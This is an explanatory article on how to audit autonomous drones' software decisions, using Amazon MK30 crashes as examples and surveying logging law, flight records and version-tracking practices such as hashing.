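# How to audit the decisions of autonomous drones

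## What a drone decides and what an audit asks

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft whose onboard software chooses at least some of its actions in flight without a person approving each one. The software may pick a route, steer round an obstacle, choose a place to land, abandon a mission or, on some military drones, select a target. In an audit, someone able to check the evidence examines such decisions against stated questions and standards. An audit may follow a crash, a complaint or a flight on which nothing went wrong.

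On 21 February 2025, Amazon was testing a function called Safe Contingent Landing on one of its MK30 delivery drones, an aircraft of up to 82 pounds (37 kilograms), at Pendleton, Oregon. Amazon describes the function as a controlled early end to a mission, for events such as sudden wind, a cell tower outage or unexpected emergency air traffic, in which the drone scans the ground with cameras and radar for a clear spot. Staff deliberately put a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone above the MK30 while it hovered there. The MK30 detected the second drone and descended, struck the cart on the way down, and stopped on the ground beside it. It then made an unplanned climb straight up, began to oscillate, and crashed. The crash injured nobody but substantially damaged the wing struts and fuselage.

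The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates civil aviation accidents, got this sequence of events from Amazon and did not travel to the scene. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, published in May 2025, gives the probable cause as the aircraft's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control and impact with the ground. One of its two findings concerns the ground equipment, and the other is listed under "Aircraft control - Pilot". Amazon told the NTSB that no mechanical failure or malfunction preceded the accident. The report does not explain why a drone that had already landed took off again.

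### Three questions about one flight

Three questions are easy to confuse: what the drone did, why its software did it, and whether that was acceptable. The public answers for Pendleton differ considerably in quality.

The known outline of the drone's actions doesn't include the height or time of each step, or show whether the drone had detected the cart before hitting it. To fill these gaps, an auditor needs the decision history, which is the time-ordered record of what the drone sensed, concluded, considered and did. A video from the edge of the field would show only what the drone did.

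The drone had an obvious reason to descend, since there was traffic overhead, but its ascent has several possible explanations. The software may have failed to register that the drone was on the ground and kept trying to regain height. It may have registered the landing correctly, treated the delivery as finished, and begun the climb that normally follows. The blow from the cart may have upset a sensor, so that the software corrected for a movement that was not happening. Or a person may have sent a command. These are conjectures, and the NTSB's account fits all of them, though each would require a different repair. Amazon's assurance about malfunctions does not rule out many of them either, because software can run as written and still do something nobody wanted.

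An explanation also holds only for the software that was flying. An audit therefore depends on curation, which means keeping an exact, dated inventory of the code, models, settings and data that make up the drone's algorithms. An engineer who finds a plausible fault in this month's version can use it to explain a February flight only if the inventory shows that the drone had the same fault then.

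Whether the behaviour was acceptable depends on which standard is applied. Tests are meant to reveal faults, so a crash that hurt nobody on a test range might count as a useful result. A drone that lands and then springs up again has failed badly by the standard of what a customer could tolerate in a backyard. In its probable cause finding, the NTSB applies one standard, clearance from obstacles, and treats what came after as loss of control.

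The board lists a 45-year-old commercial pilot with 215 hours on the type but does not state whether he gave any command between the descent and the crash. A reader also cannot tell from the heading of the pilot finding whether he flew badly, supervised badly, or only held the title of pilot while software flew the drone.

That matters for accountability, the duty of a person or organisation to explain and answer for a decision to someone who can impose consequences. A drone cannot owe this duty, so it falls to the people behind the drone, and there are usually several of them. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 published algorithm audits, quotes Wieringa's definition of algorithmic accountability as a "networked account" that follows a system through the stages of its life. For the MK30, the network would include the people who wrote the landing rules, trained the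 vision models, approved the test and supervised the flight.

### Where the decisions are

Most working drones run on several software modules rather than one large AI model. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design as a set of modules that pass messages to one another, some learned and some hand-written. A learned module, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training data rather than written rules. Hand-written modules typically include the autopilot, the onboard program that estimates the drone's state, runs its flight modes and drives its motors. Some drones carry only the small computer that runs the autopilot, while others add a second "companion" computer, as described in the documentation for PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. PX4's public documentation is a convenient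 source of examples, which illustrate the kind of software involved but are not evidence about the MK30.

For an auditor, a decision is any point where different inputs or settings would have changed the software's output and, as a result, the drone's flight. This definition does not require deliberation, because none of these modules deliberates.

**Sensing and state estimation.** Accelerometers, gyroscopes, satellite receivers and other sensors deliver raw readings. A program that PX4's developers call an estimator combines them into a vehicle state, such as the aircraft's tilt. The mathematics is usually hand-written. The software at this layer decides which readings to keep trusting and what they add up to. It must even infer whether the aircraft has landed. PX4 concludes that a multicopter has landed only after it passes through three successive states, each with its own conditions.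 If someone enters the wrong throttle value for hovering, the software may infer ground contact in mid-air, turn the motors down and immediately turn them up again.

Errors here can crash an aircraft even when every later layer works properly. Two Amazon MK30s crashed at Pendleton in December 2024 because of incorrect altitude readings while the company was testing a software upgrade, according to *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* in the aviation magazine FLYING.

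**Perception.** The next layer turns camera, radar or laser data into statements about the surroundings, such as the location of a person, a cart or another aircraft. Learned components are most common in this layer. Amazon says the MK30's perception system uses machine learning to identify people, animals, obstacles and other aircraft. Very small drones are also moving to learned perception. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of the field, attributes this shift to the memory and computing that classical mapping demands, often too much for an aircraft under 50 grams. The review also describes a design that runs flight stabilisation on a separate processor so that slow image analysis cannot delay it. The decision in perception is a classification, together with the level of confidence at which the software acts on it, and if the network misses a cart, the planner treats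 that ground as empty.

**Planning.** A planner chooses the overall route and the short detours around obstacles that turn up. It usually uses hand-written search methods such as A*, which looks for the path through a map with the lowest total penalty, so much of the decision depends on what the programmers chose to penalize. Some planning happens before take-off and off the aircraft. Amazon generates flight paths from a detailed model of the area that includes known buildings, bridges and power lines, and relies on the drone's own detection for anything missing from the model. An audit of only the onboard computer would miss those earlier choices.

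Some planners are learned, and these often run alongside conventional ones. *The Unified Autonomy Stack* (2026) describes a design for flying and ground robots that combines map-based planning with navigation policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward). It also includes safety filters that can alter the path when a sensor detects something close. The original path and the filter's correction are separate decisions, and an auditor who sees only the path flown cannot tell them apart.

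**Flight modes and failsafes.** A flight mode is a named pattern of behaviour, such as holding position, returning home or landing. A failsafe is a pre-set response to a fault or a lost signal. Both are normally hand-written rules with adjustable thresholds. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* ranks failsafe responses by severity, from a warning through holding, returning, landing and stopping the motors to termination, which shuts down all control. When several failsafes trigger at once, the drone takes the most severe response. For most failsafes, it first holds its position for a set number of seconds so that a person can step in. A report of nearby air traffic can trigger anything from a warning to termination, depending on settings that somebody chose before the flight.

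An auditor who looks only at recorded actions in this layer can miss a failsafe that should have triggered but didn't. PX4, for instance, offers a failsafe that sends the drone home when the remaining battery time falls to the time needed for the return. If the software has no estimate of remaining flight time, the failsafe never triggers and no warning appears. This can happen when nobody has entered the capacity of a battery that PX4 measures itself, a setting that is blank by default.

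The MK30 also has a separate computer that monitors the main flight control program and can hand the aircraft to a backup controller and start a return home. The NTSB's account also leaves out whether this happened at Pendleton.

**Motor control.** At the lowest level, a controller compares the drone's estimated state with the state it should be in and computes a correction, which a "mixer" translates into a command for each motor. Most of PX4's motion-sensor drivers publish data 250 times a second, so nobody would want to audit every correction as a separate decision. The choices worth examining are mostly the control parameters, adjustable numbers that determine, for example, how strongly the autopilot corrects a speed error. People usually choose them on the ground.

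Hand-written control is still the norm here, with exceptions. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025), a team at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology replaced the autopilot's chain of controllers with a neural network that commands the motors directly. PX4's *Neural Network Control* now covers two modules for flying multirotors by neural network, which the developers both label experimental.

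Errors travel down the chain of layers and accumulate, as *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier designs. A layer whose output looks absurd may have responded correctly to a bad input. The chain also helps auditors, who can check each message between modules to find where things first went wrong. But *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), a survey of drones that follow spoken or written instructions, traces a move from separate stages towards "end-to-end" policies, in which one network does most of the processing from sensor data to flight command. Such drones have far fewer internal messages to inspect.

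### Code, tests and records

The three main ways to examine a drone's decisions are reading the source code, testing the software's behaviour, and reviewing records of past flights.

Code shows what the software can do and under what conditions. Anyone who reads PX4's failsafe rules can work out which response takes priority when two are triggered. But the rules depend on settings, so the code alone gives only a conditional answer, and it doesn't show which branch ran on a given flight. Reading the code of a learned component reveals even less. A neural network's code is mostly routine arithmetic, and the difference between a good detector and a bad one lies in many trained numbers that mean little to a human reader.

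This difficulty worried more than 60 engineering and policy experts at a Berkeley workshop. The workshop's report on small drones, *Emerging Technology and Policy Co-Design Considerations for the Safe and Transparent Use* (Gupta, Bayen and colleagues, 2022), contrasts conventional aircraft software, which has strict audit procedures, with deep neural networks that can be "uninterpretable, unauditable". "Unauditable" is too strong if an audit includes more than reading the network, because a network that nobody can read can still be tested, and its inputs and outputs can be recorded.

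Testing shows what the software does in conditions the tester has set up. Jiang and colleagues describe four stages of testing: simulation with the real software, simulation with the real flight hardware attached, flights in an enclosed space, and flights in the open. Simulation can be repeated exactly, and it can show what happens when a sensor fails without crashing an aircraft. Jiang and colleagues report that many commercial developers skip simulation and rely on real flights alone. Tests cannot cover everything. Amazon had put the MK30 through more than 6,300 test flights before the US regulator cleared it for customers in October 2024. Four months later, an unplanned take-off followed a combination of a cart and a second drone. A test conducted after an accident shows what the software would do in similar conditions, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it did.

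Only records provide direct evidence about a particular past flight. The main one is the flight log, the file in which an autopilot stores sensor readings, states, commands and events. A log can establish that the drone was in a certain mode when it began to climb. But it contains only what somebody arranged to record, and it rarely shows why something happened. The auditor has to go back to the code to learn what can switch the drone into that mode, and then run a test to confirm the explanation.

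The general literature on auditing algorithms offers limited help with records. Bandy sorts audits into five methods. One is obtaining and analysing the code, which he considers underexplored. The other four collect a system's outputs from outside, for instance with programs that pose as users. Collecting outputs suits questions such as whether a search engine treats groups of people differently, because the answer is a pattern over many cases. But a drone audit often concerns a single decision that took a second or two and may never recur in the same form.

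### Who asks

*Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from the four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), points out that different parties want different things from an audit. It also warns that an audit without commonly agreed standards can give advice but not assurance. The paper counts aviation among the more tightly regulated exceptions, though long-standing aircraft rules do not by themselves settle how a vision network should treat a cart.

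The maker needs the most detail. It has to find the line of code, the setting or the gap in the training data, and to know whether the rest of the fleet shares it. An operator needs to know whether to keep flying tomorrow, and whether its own staff chose the settings and followed the procedures. Amazon both makes and operates the MK30, so at Pendleton one company built the aircraft, ran the test and supplied the account of what happened.

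A safety investigator such as the NTSB looks for the cause of an accident to prevent a recurrence, and does not assign blame. The regulator, which in the United States is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has to determine whether the flight complied with the rules and whether the operator should keep its permission to fly. The two do not always investigate the same cases. After an MK30 drone cut through an internet cable in Waco, Texas, in November 2025, the FAA opened an inquiry, but FLYING reported that the NTSB classified the event as needing no action on its part.

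A court has to connect the harm to a person or a company, and the other side must have had a chance to challenge the evidence. A likely cause that satisfies an engineer may not be enough for a court if nobody can show that the log is complete or that the software being examined is the software the drone was running.

People who are injured or whose property is damaged need a plain explanation of what happened and who is responsible, but they have the least access to that information. Jackson and Cooper (2026) reported in *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo* that an Amazon drone crashed outside Detroit in November 2026 after making a delivery to a customer's backyard. The FAA and the NTSB are investigating, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*. Until they finish, people on the ground depend largely on what the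 company chooses to tell them.

Such statements can be hard to use. When an Amazon drone came down on a sidewalk in October 2025, the company told DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, that its perception system "worked exactly as it was designed" in finding a place to land. Amazon was judging whether the landing was acceptable, using its own design as the standard. The statement attributes the landing to unnamed "external factors" and does not mention what the cameras picked up or which other landing spots the software rejected.

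## Which records and explanations the law requires

Amazon could leave the rejected landing spots out of its statement to DroneXL because no US drone rule entitles the public to such details. As of early December 2026, the law mostly requires drone operators to keep basic paperwork, report serious accidents and preserve any data that exists after an accident. It rarely specifies what makers must have a drone record about its decisions in flight, and it almost never requires an explanation of those decisions.

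| Rule | Who must comply | What they must record | How long they must keep it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Automatic logs of events | At least six months | Adopted 2024; duties for AI in products start in August 2027 at the earliest; aircraft largely exempt |
| EU drone operating rules (2019/947) | Operators of medium-risk flights | Flights, unusual events, maintenance, staff training | Three years | In force |
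| US Part 107 | Pilots of drones under 55 pounds | No flight log; a report after certain accidents | No log to keep | In force |
| US accident rules (Part 830) | Operators, after an accident or serious incident | Nothing new; they must preserve existing records | Until the NTSB releases them | In force |
| US Part 108 | Operators and makers of drones that fly out of sight | Final text not public | Final text not public | Due 7 December 2026 |
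| US Directive 3000.09 | US military | Auditable methods, data sources and design documents | No set period | 2023 version |
| UN instrument on autonomous weapons | States | Undecided | Undecided | Drafting in 2027 and 2028 |
| UN Regulation 157 (cars) | Makers of cars with automated lane keeping | Switches between driver and system, emergency manoeuvres, failures | 2,500 entries, or about six months of use | In force, but not in the US |

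### Europe's logging duty and its gap for aircraft

The European Union's AI Act contains the nearest thing to a general duty to keep a decision history. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider (the company that develops the system) and the organisation that uses it. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. For most systems, Article 12 does not specify which events to record, so a log that noted each obstacle alert without the camera image behind it might satisfy the Act without showing an auditor what triggered the alert.

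These duties may not apply to a drone's obstacle detector, even if it meets the Act's test for high-risk AI. AI counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law requires an outside body to check. Annex I of the Act divides the relevant product laws into two lists. Products under Section A, such as lifts and medical devices, are subject to the full set of duties. Section B contains laws with their own approval systems, including Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's basic aviation law, and the entry expressly mentions unmanned aircraft. Article 2 exempts Section B products from nearly all of the Act, including Articles 12 and 19.

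The remaining provision requires the European Commission to take the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act into account when it writes detailed aviation rules about AI safety components. This is a looser obligation than applying them. The section includes Article 12, on the ability to produce logs, but not Article 19, on keeping them for six months. Aviation law may therefore come to require that a drone's AI can produce logs, while the AI Act would not require anyone to keep them for that long.

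The exemption covers the AI that makes the aircraft safe, but may not cover other AI on board. The Act separately lists high-risk uses, including identifying people remotely by their faces. For this use, Article 12 requires logs to include at least the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A police drone might therefore have to log a face match but not a sudden turn that took it over a crowd.

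The Act's right to an explanation applies to the same list of uses. Article 86 lets a person ask for the main elements of a decision that relied on a listed system and had legal or similarly serious effects, such as a refusal of credit. The right does not extend to a homeowner whose roof a drone has hit. Article 2 also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act does not apply to an army's strike drone.

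Aviation regulators are moving slowly towards their own requirement. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that asks applicants to provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain an AI system's behaviour after a flight. This is closer to what an auditor needs than Article 12, because applicants start with what needs explaining and then decide what data to record. However, the guidance covers only AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and EASA has left more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which are meant to put the AI Act's requirements into aviation terms.

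In the meantime, European operators are subject to Implementing Regulation 2019/947, which puts medium-risk operations, including many flights beyond the pilot's sight, into a "specific" category. An operator in this category must keep information on its flights, including any unusual technical or operational events, for three years. It must also keep maintenance and training records. An auditor can use these records to establish who flew, when, and whether the same kind of event had happened before. The records don't have to include anything about the alternatives the software evaluated, unless the authority that approved the operation asked for it.

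The EU's new Product Liability Directive may do more for people on the ground. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form. If the maker fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive does not require drones to record anything, but it gives makers that have data a reason to disclose it. It may also give badly advised makers a reason to collect less.

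### The unfinished American rule

US law has no general equivalent of Article 12. Part 107, the FAA's rule for commercial drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms), does not require a flight log. The pilot must report an accident within ten days if it seriously injures someone, knocks someone unconscious or does more than $500 of damage to other people's property. The report can be a short account in the pilot's own words.

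Amazon's MK30 drone is too heavy for Part 107, and Amazon flies deliveries under Part 135, the rules for small air carriers, with exemptions. Whether Part 135 requires a flight recorder depends on the number of passenger seats, and a drone has none. Seat count was a reasonable measure of the stakes when everyone at risk was on board.

Part 108 is meant to replace this patchwork for flights beyond visual line of sight, where the operator cannot see the drone. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that operators now need an individual waiver for most such flights under Part 107. The proposal would allow routine flights below 400 feet (120 metres) by drones of up to 1,320 pounds (600 kilograms), according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). That weight limit would cover the MK30 and aircraft many times heavier.

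Congress gave the FAA four months to propose the Part 108 rule and another 16 months to finish it (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA missed the first deadline, September 2024, by almost a year. It published the proposal on 7 August 2025, which makes the final rule due on 7 December 2026. On 10 July, the FAA sent its final version to the White House office that reviews regulations. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) noted that the substance of this version was not yet public, and the review was still under way on 3 December. The proposal is therefore weak evidence of what operators will have to record.

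A rule about flying can also create a need for records. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft would have to give way to a Part 108 drone in some circumstances if they were not broadcasting their position through ADS-B Out, the standard system, or other approved equipment. Ryan lists several exceptions, including aircraft that are arriving at or leaving an airport and flights over the most densely populated areas. To determine which aircraft should have given way in a near miss, an auditor would need to know whether the crewed one was broadcasting, where both were, and whether an exception applied, so a log of only the drone's own path would not be enough. The auditor would also want to know whether the drone received the broadcast, since its planner could not distinguish a failed receiver from an aircraft that was not broadcasting.

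These are also the contested provisions. In January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period on its proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, to ask specifically about electronic broadcasting and right of way. A later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

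The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, writes its operating standards for remotely piloted aircraft with international flights in mind. Any recorder requirements in those standards do not cover a delivery across town.

### When an investigation begins

When no rule requires a log, much depends on whether an official investigator asks for one. Under the NTSB's regulations, a drone crash is an accident if someone dies or is seriously injured, or if the drone has an airworthiness certificate or approval and is substantially damaged. Damage to other people's property does not make a crash an accident, but the operator must notify the NTSB if the repair would cost more than $25,000.

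After an accident or notifiable incident, the operator must preserve the wreckage and all related records, including recordings, until the NTSB takes or releases them. The operator must also keep its internal reports and memoranda about the event. This is probably the strongest record-keeping duty for US drone operators, but it applies only after the event, so investigators may still lack data that the drone never stored.

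The cable incident in Waco appears to have fallen below the threshold, because it injured nobody and a household cable costs far less than $25,000. Amazon said the drone then made a safe contingent landing. The FAA can end its inquiry without publishing a finding of cause.

The NTSB reported on the Pendleton test-range crash because the aircraft was badly damaged. It did not investigate the Waco incident, in which a drone flew into a cable on a routine delivery in a residential area. For anyone auditing decisions, Waco raises the more pressing question of whether the perception system could detect thin wires at all. The threshold for an investigation is based on harm, so when a bad decision does little harm, the operator remains the main judge of its own software.

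European law similarly lets investigators decline a case if the drone needed no certificate or declaration and nobody died or was seriously injured. In deciding, they consider what they expect to learn, which gives them a reason to look at a harmless but puzzling flight.

### What cars must record

Regulators can require a limited record of decisions, as they do for automated cars. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. The car must store a time-stamped entry whenever the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, or has a severe failure. For some of these events, the entry also gives the reason, such as the driver turning the wheel. The memory must hold 2,500 entries, or about six months of use.

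A list like this takes up very little storage. Had a similar rule covered the MK30 at Pendleton, the record would have shown whether a person or the software started the second climb and whether the backup controller had taken over, but not how the drone interpreted its camera images of the cart. Regulation 157 was written for vehicles whose driver might have to take back control, so it focuses on who was in charge. A drone version would need more entries about failsafes and landing choices. Voluntary proposals such as the standard IEEE 7001 and the "ethical black box" go further.

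The United States does not apply Regulation 157. Its own rule, Part 563, specifies what a car's event data recorder must capture but does not require carmakers to install one. The required data include speed, braking and accelerator position just before a crash. In December 2024 the road safety regulator lengthened this period from 5 seconds to 20. The required data do not show whether an automated system was driving. In 2026 the NTSB found federal data-recording requirements lacking. The rules for American drones are no weaker in this respect than those for cars, but the car rules set a low standard.

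### Military drones

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US defense department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires systems that use AI to follow the department's ethical principles. One of these, traceability, calls for "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". This wording covers how people built the system. It would help an investigator find out which data was used to train a target detector, but it does not require the drone to record why it selected a particular vehicle.

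International talks have come close to addressing that second matter. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) spent three years on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Its December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes these as weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still qualifies if a person has set the target's parameters beforehand, so the description would cover a drone that searches for a type of vehicle chosen by its operator.

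Several provisions of the December draft could help an auditor. States "must" have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may violate international humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict. They "should" make sure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human involvement, including by learning during the mission. If a state followed this, an investigator would at least be examining parameters that a person had approved. But the draft does not require states to log anything. One could argue that the duty to investigate implies a duty to keep records, because a state cannot investigate effectively without them. A state that didn't want to keep records could answer that interviews and radio traffic are enough, and the investigation is internal in any case.

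By July 2026 the draft had become more specific. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described paragraph 39(c) as requiring the operation of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep the paragraph. It linked these qualities to a prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and so to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. On this argument, traceability helps armies comply with a ban that already binds all of them.

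The same paper shows what such a record would have to contain. The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and returns to civilian use before the strike. An audit of that strike would have to establish when the weapon, or the people who launched it, last had evidence of how the bus was being used. A log that stored only "bus" and a confidence score would not show this, even if the classification was correct.

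The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed to the text, which was not public at the time. The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, but did not say which, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Paragraph 39(c) of the July draft therefore does not prove that states agreed to traceability in September.

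When the review conference considered the report in November, the United States, Russia and others opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which was enough to block it because the convention works by consensus, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported or were open to such negotiations. The conference instead told the experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and left open whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward, but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

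Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The states that want a treaty answer that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. For at least two more years, practice will match Russia's position, because no international rule on autonomous weapons will specify what an army's drones must record or for how long. An outsider examining a strike will have to rely on whatever records the army chose to keep and is willing to release.

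## Recording which software, models and settings were flying

A flight log rarely shows why a drone acted as it did, so an auditor has to examine the rules, thresholds and sensor code that were on board that day. If nobody knows exactly which versions those were, the auditor may test the wrong program, fail to reproduce the fault, and wrongly rule out the software as the cause of the crash.

### Two crashes in four minutes

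On 16 December 2024, an Amazon MK30 dropped a package at a dummy house on the Pendleton test range and flew back to an asphalt pad to land. At 217 feet (66 metres), it cut power to its six propellers. Four minutes later, a second MK30 cut power at 183 feet (56 metres). A fall from either height lasts about four seconds, so a supervising pilot has almost no time to react.

*Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, uses NTSB documents to trace the crashes to a software update. The update had made the drones' lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, more easily confused by rain. False lidar readings led the software to register a landing and shut down the motors. The NTSB also told the New York Post that the incorrect altitude reading came from "a new software installation", according to DroneDJ's *Amazon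 delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025).

In this account, the evidence for a faulty update and a false altitude is firmer than the evidence for rain. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a third-party copy of the NTSB's record for one of the crashes, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power. It mentions neither rain nor lidar. FLYING reported that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day, but Bloomberg described both drones as flying through light rain. A shower over the range might have missed the nearest weather station, or something other than rain might have disrupted the sensor.

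The phrase "loss of engine power" could also mislead, since it would equally describe a dead battery. In Bloomberg's account, the software shut off the motors. To find out why, an auditor would need the software version that flew, the version before it, and proof that these were the right files.

### Tying files to a flight

A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, provides much of that proof. One common hash function, SHA-256, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

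When a maker releases a version, it can hash every file and put the results in a dated list called a manifest. Hashing the manifest itself gives one 64-character string that stands for the whole release. At power-up, the drone's computer hashes the files it has loaded and writes the results into the flight log. After a crash, the auditor looks up those hashes in the manifest, retrieves the matching files from an archive, and hashes them again to check that nobody has swapped them. (Makers can also chain hashes together to protect the log.)

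The archive is essential because nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash. If one setting changes, the new hash shows that the settings file is different, but not which setting changed. The check at power-up is equally essential because a manifest alone shows only what the maker meant to install.

Someone who can replace the software may also be able to replace the program that computes the hashes. One defence is a signed bootloader, a small program that starts the autopilot only if its firmware is signed with an approved key. *Creating Tamperproof Firmware*, from the open-source autopilot project ArduPilot, explains how to build one. A valid signature shows that a keyholder once approved the firmware, but an old release with a known fault may still have one, so the log also has to identify the version.

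### What the inventory contains

Some autopilots already record part of this information. According to PX4's *ULog File Format*, each log opens with basic information, including the software version and the initial parameter values. The version is an identifier such as "7f65e01" from Git, which developers use to track changes to source code. It identifies the source code but not necessarily the compiled program the drone runs, because the same source can produce different programs if the compiler or build options change.

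If a build is reproducible, an auditor can check that the program on a drone came from the archived source by compiling that source and comparing the hash of the result with the hash of the program. 3mdeb (2019), a firmware company, defines a reproducible build as one that produces exactly the same image every time. The image therefore cannot contain the time of compilation, the builder's user name or random data. If the build is not reproducible, the hashes might differ only because of a time stamp.

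Old builds are also worth keeping. ArduPilot publishes its old builds so that developers can find when a bug appeared by testing builds from a range of dates. If the bug persists once it has appeared, an auditor can halve the range with each test and search about 1,000 builds in ten tests.

**Control parameters.** Changing a single setting can change when the same code registers a landing. In PX4's *Land Detector Configuration*, one condition for detecting ground contact is that thrust falls below the minimum throttle plus 30% of the gap between the minimum and the hover setting. With a minimum of 10%, the threshold is 22% at the default hover setting of 50%, and 17.5% at a setting of 35%, which a large camera drone might need when flying without its camera. If that drone is left on the default, it can meet the thrust condition at 20% while still descending.

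An inventory should also show where each threshold came from. In June 2019, an uncrewed prototype of a passenger aircraft built by Aurora Flight Sciences crashed while landing at Manassas, Virginia. The NTSB found that the autopilot had misclassified vibration as ground contact and set the lift motors to idle. Engineers had based the threshold for detecting contact on earlier measurements of acceleration, and the vibration that day exceeded them. An auditor with only the code would see the threshold but not how little testing it was based on. The NTSB's table of aircraft details lists the type of landing gear and the maker of the motors but no software version.

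For a neural network, the inventory must include the file of trained weights, the code that prepares each image, and the minimum confidence at which the software acts on a detection. Engineers often compress a network to fit a drone's small computer, for instance by rounding its weights, and the compressed version may miss objects that the original detects. The maker should therefore keep both versions and test the one installed on the drone.

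Model cards and datasheets are common in machine learning. A model card describes what a network is for, how well it performs in different conditions, and where it is known to fail. A datasheet describes how people collected and labelled a dataset, and what the dataset leaves out. If a drone hits a wire, the datasheet might show that hardly any training images contained wires. Makers write these documents themselves, and a card can easily stay in use after the version it describes has been replaced. Putting the hash of the weights on the card at least shows which network it refers to.

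The training and test data need their own hashes, covering the labels as well as the images, because relabelling can change what a network learns even if the images stay the same. Comparing hashes also shows whether any test image is an exact copy of a training image, which would make the network look more accurate than it is. This check won't detect cropped or resized copies.

FLYING reported that two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones struck the same crane boom in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other in October 2025. With an archived copy of the area model used to plan each flight path, auditors could check whether the model included the crane and whether anyone changed it between the two collisions.

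Boundaries and flight paths can be wrong even when the software is right. On 21 December 2024, drones collided at the start of a 500-drone light show in Orlando, Florida, and one seriously injured a child. The crew had checked that the software matched on all the show computers. After a reboot, all systems showed green except those on two drones, which the crew removed. But according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, nobody had sent the final flight path file. The show was also rotated by 7 degrees, enough to move a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. The operator had set the drones' boundary to 5 metres instead of its standard 1 metre, which further reduced the safety area.

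If each drone had reported the hash of its flight-path file before take-off, the missing file would have been obvious. This check would not have caught the rotation if the error was already in the approved file, because matching hashes show that two files are identical, not that they are correct.

**Sensor firmware.** Many sensors run their own software, which makes the reports about the MK30 hard to interpret. DroneDJ describes a change that made the lidar more sensitive. That could mean new firmware inside the sensor or a new setting in the Amazon code that interprets its readings. If the inventory listed the two separately, an auditor would know which one to test.

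A change record should include the problem the change was meant to solve, who tested it and under what conditions, and who approved it. Without these details, an auditor can tell that a threshold changed but not whether anyone had considered the danger.

### The Pendleton chain

At Pendleton, investigators might have learned as much from the hardware list as from the software version. The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had two squat switches, metal prongs under its body that push in when the aircraft touches the ground. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the MK27 registered a landing when two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30.

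Bloomberg could not establish the reason for the removal. Engineers often remove parts to save weight and cost. A change in delivery method may also explain it, since Amazon designed the MK27 to be able to land in backyards, whereas the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet (4 metres). A change record would give the reason and show whether anyone had assessed how the removal affected landing detection.

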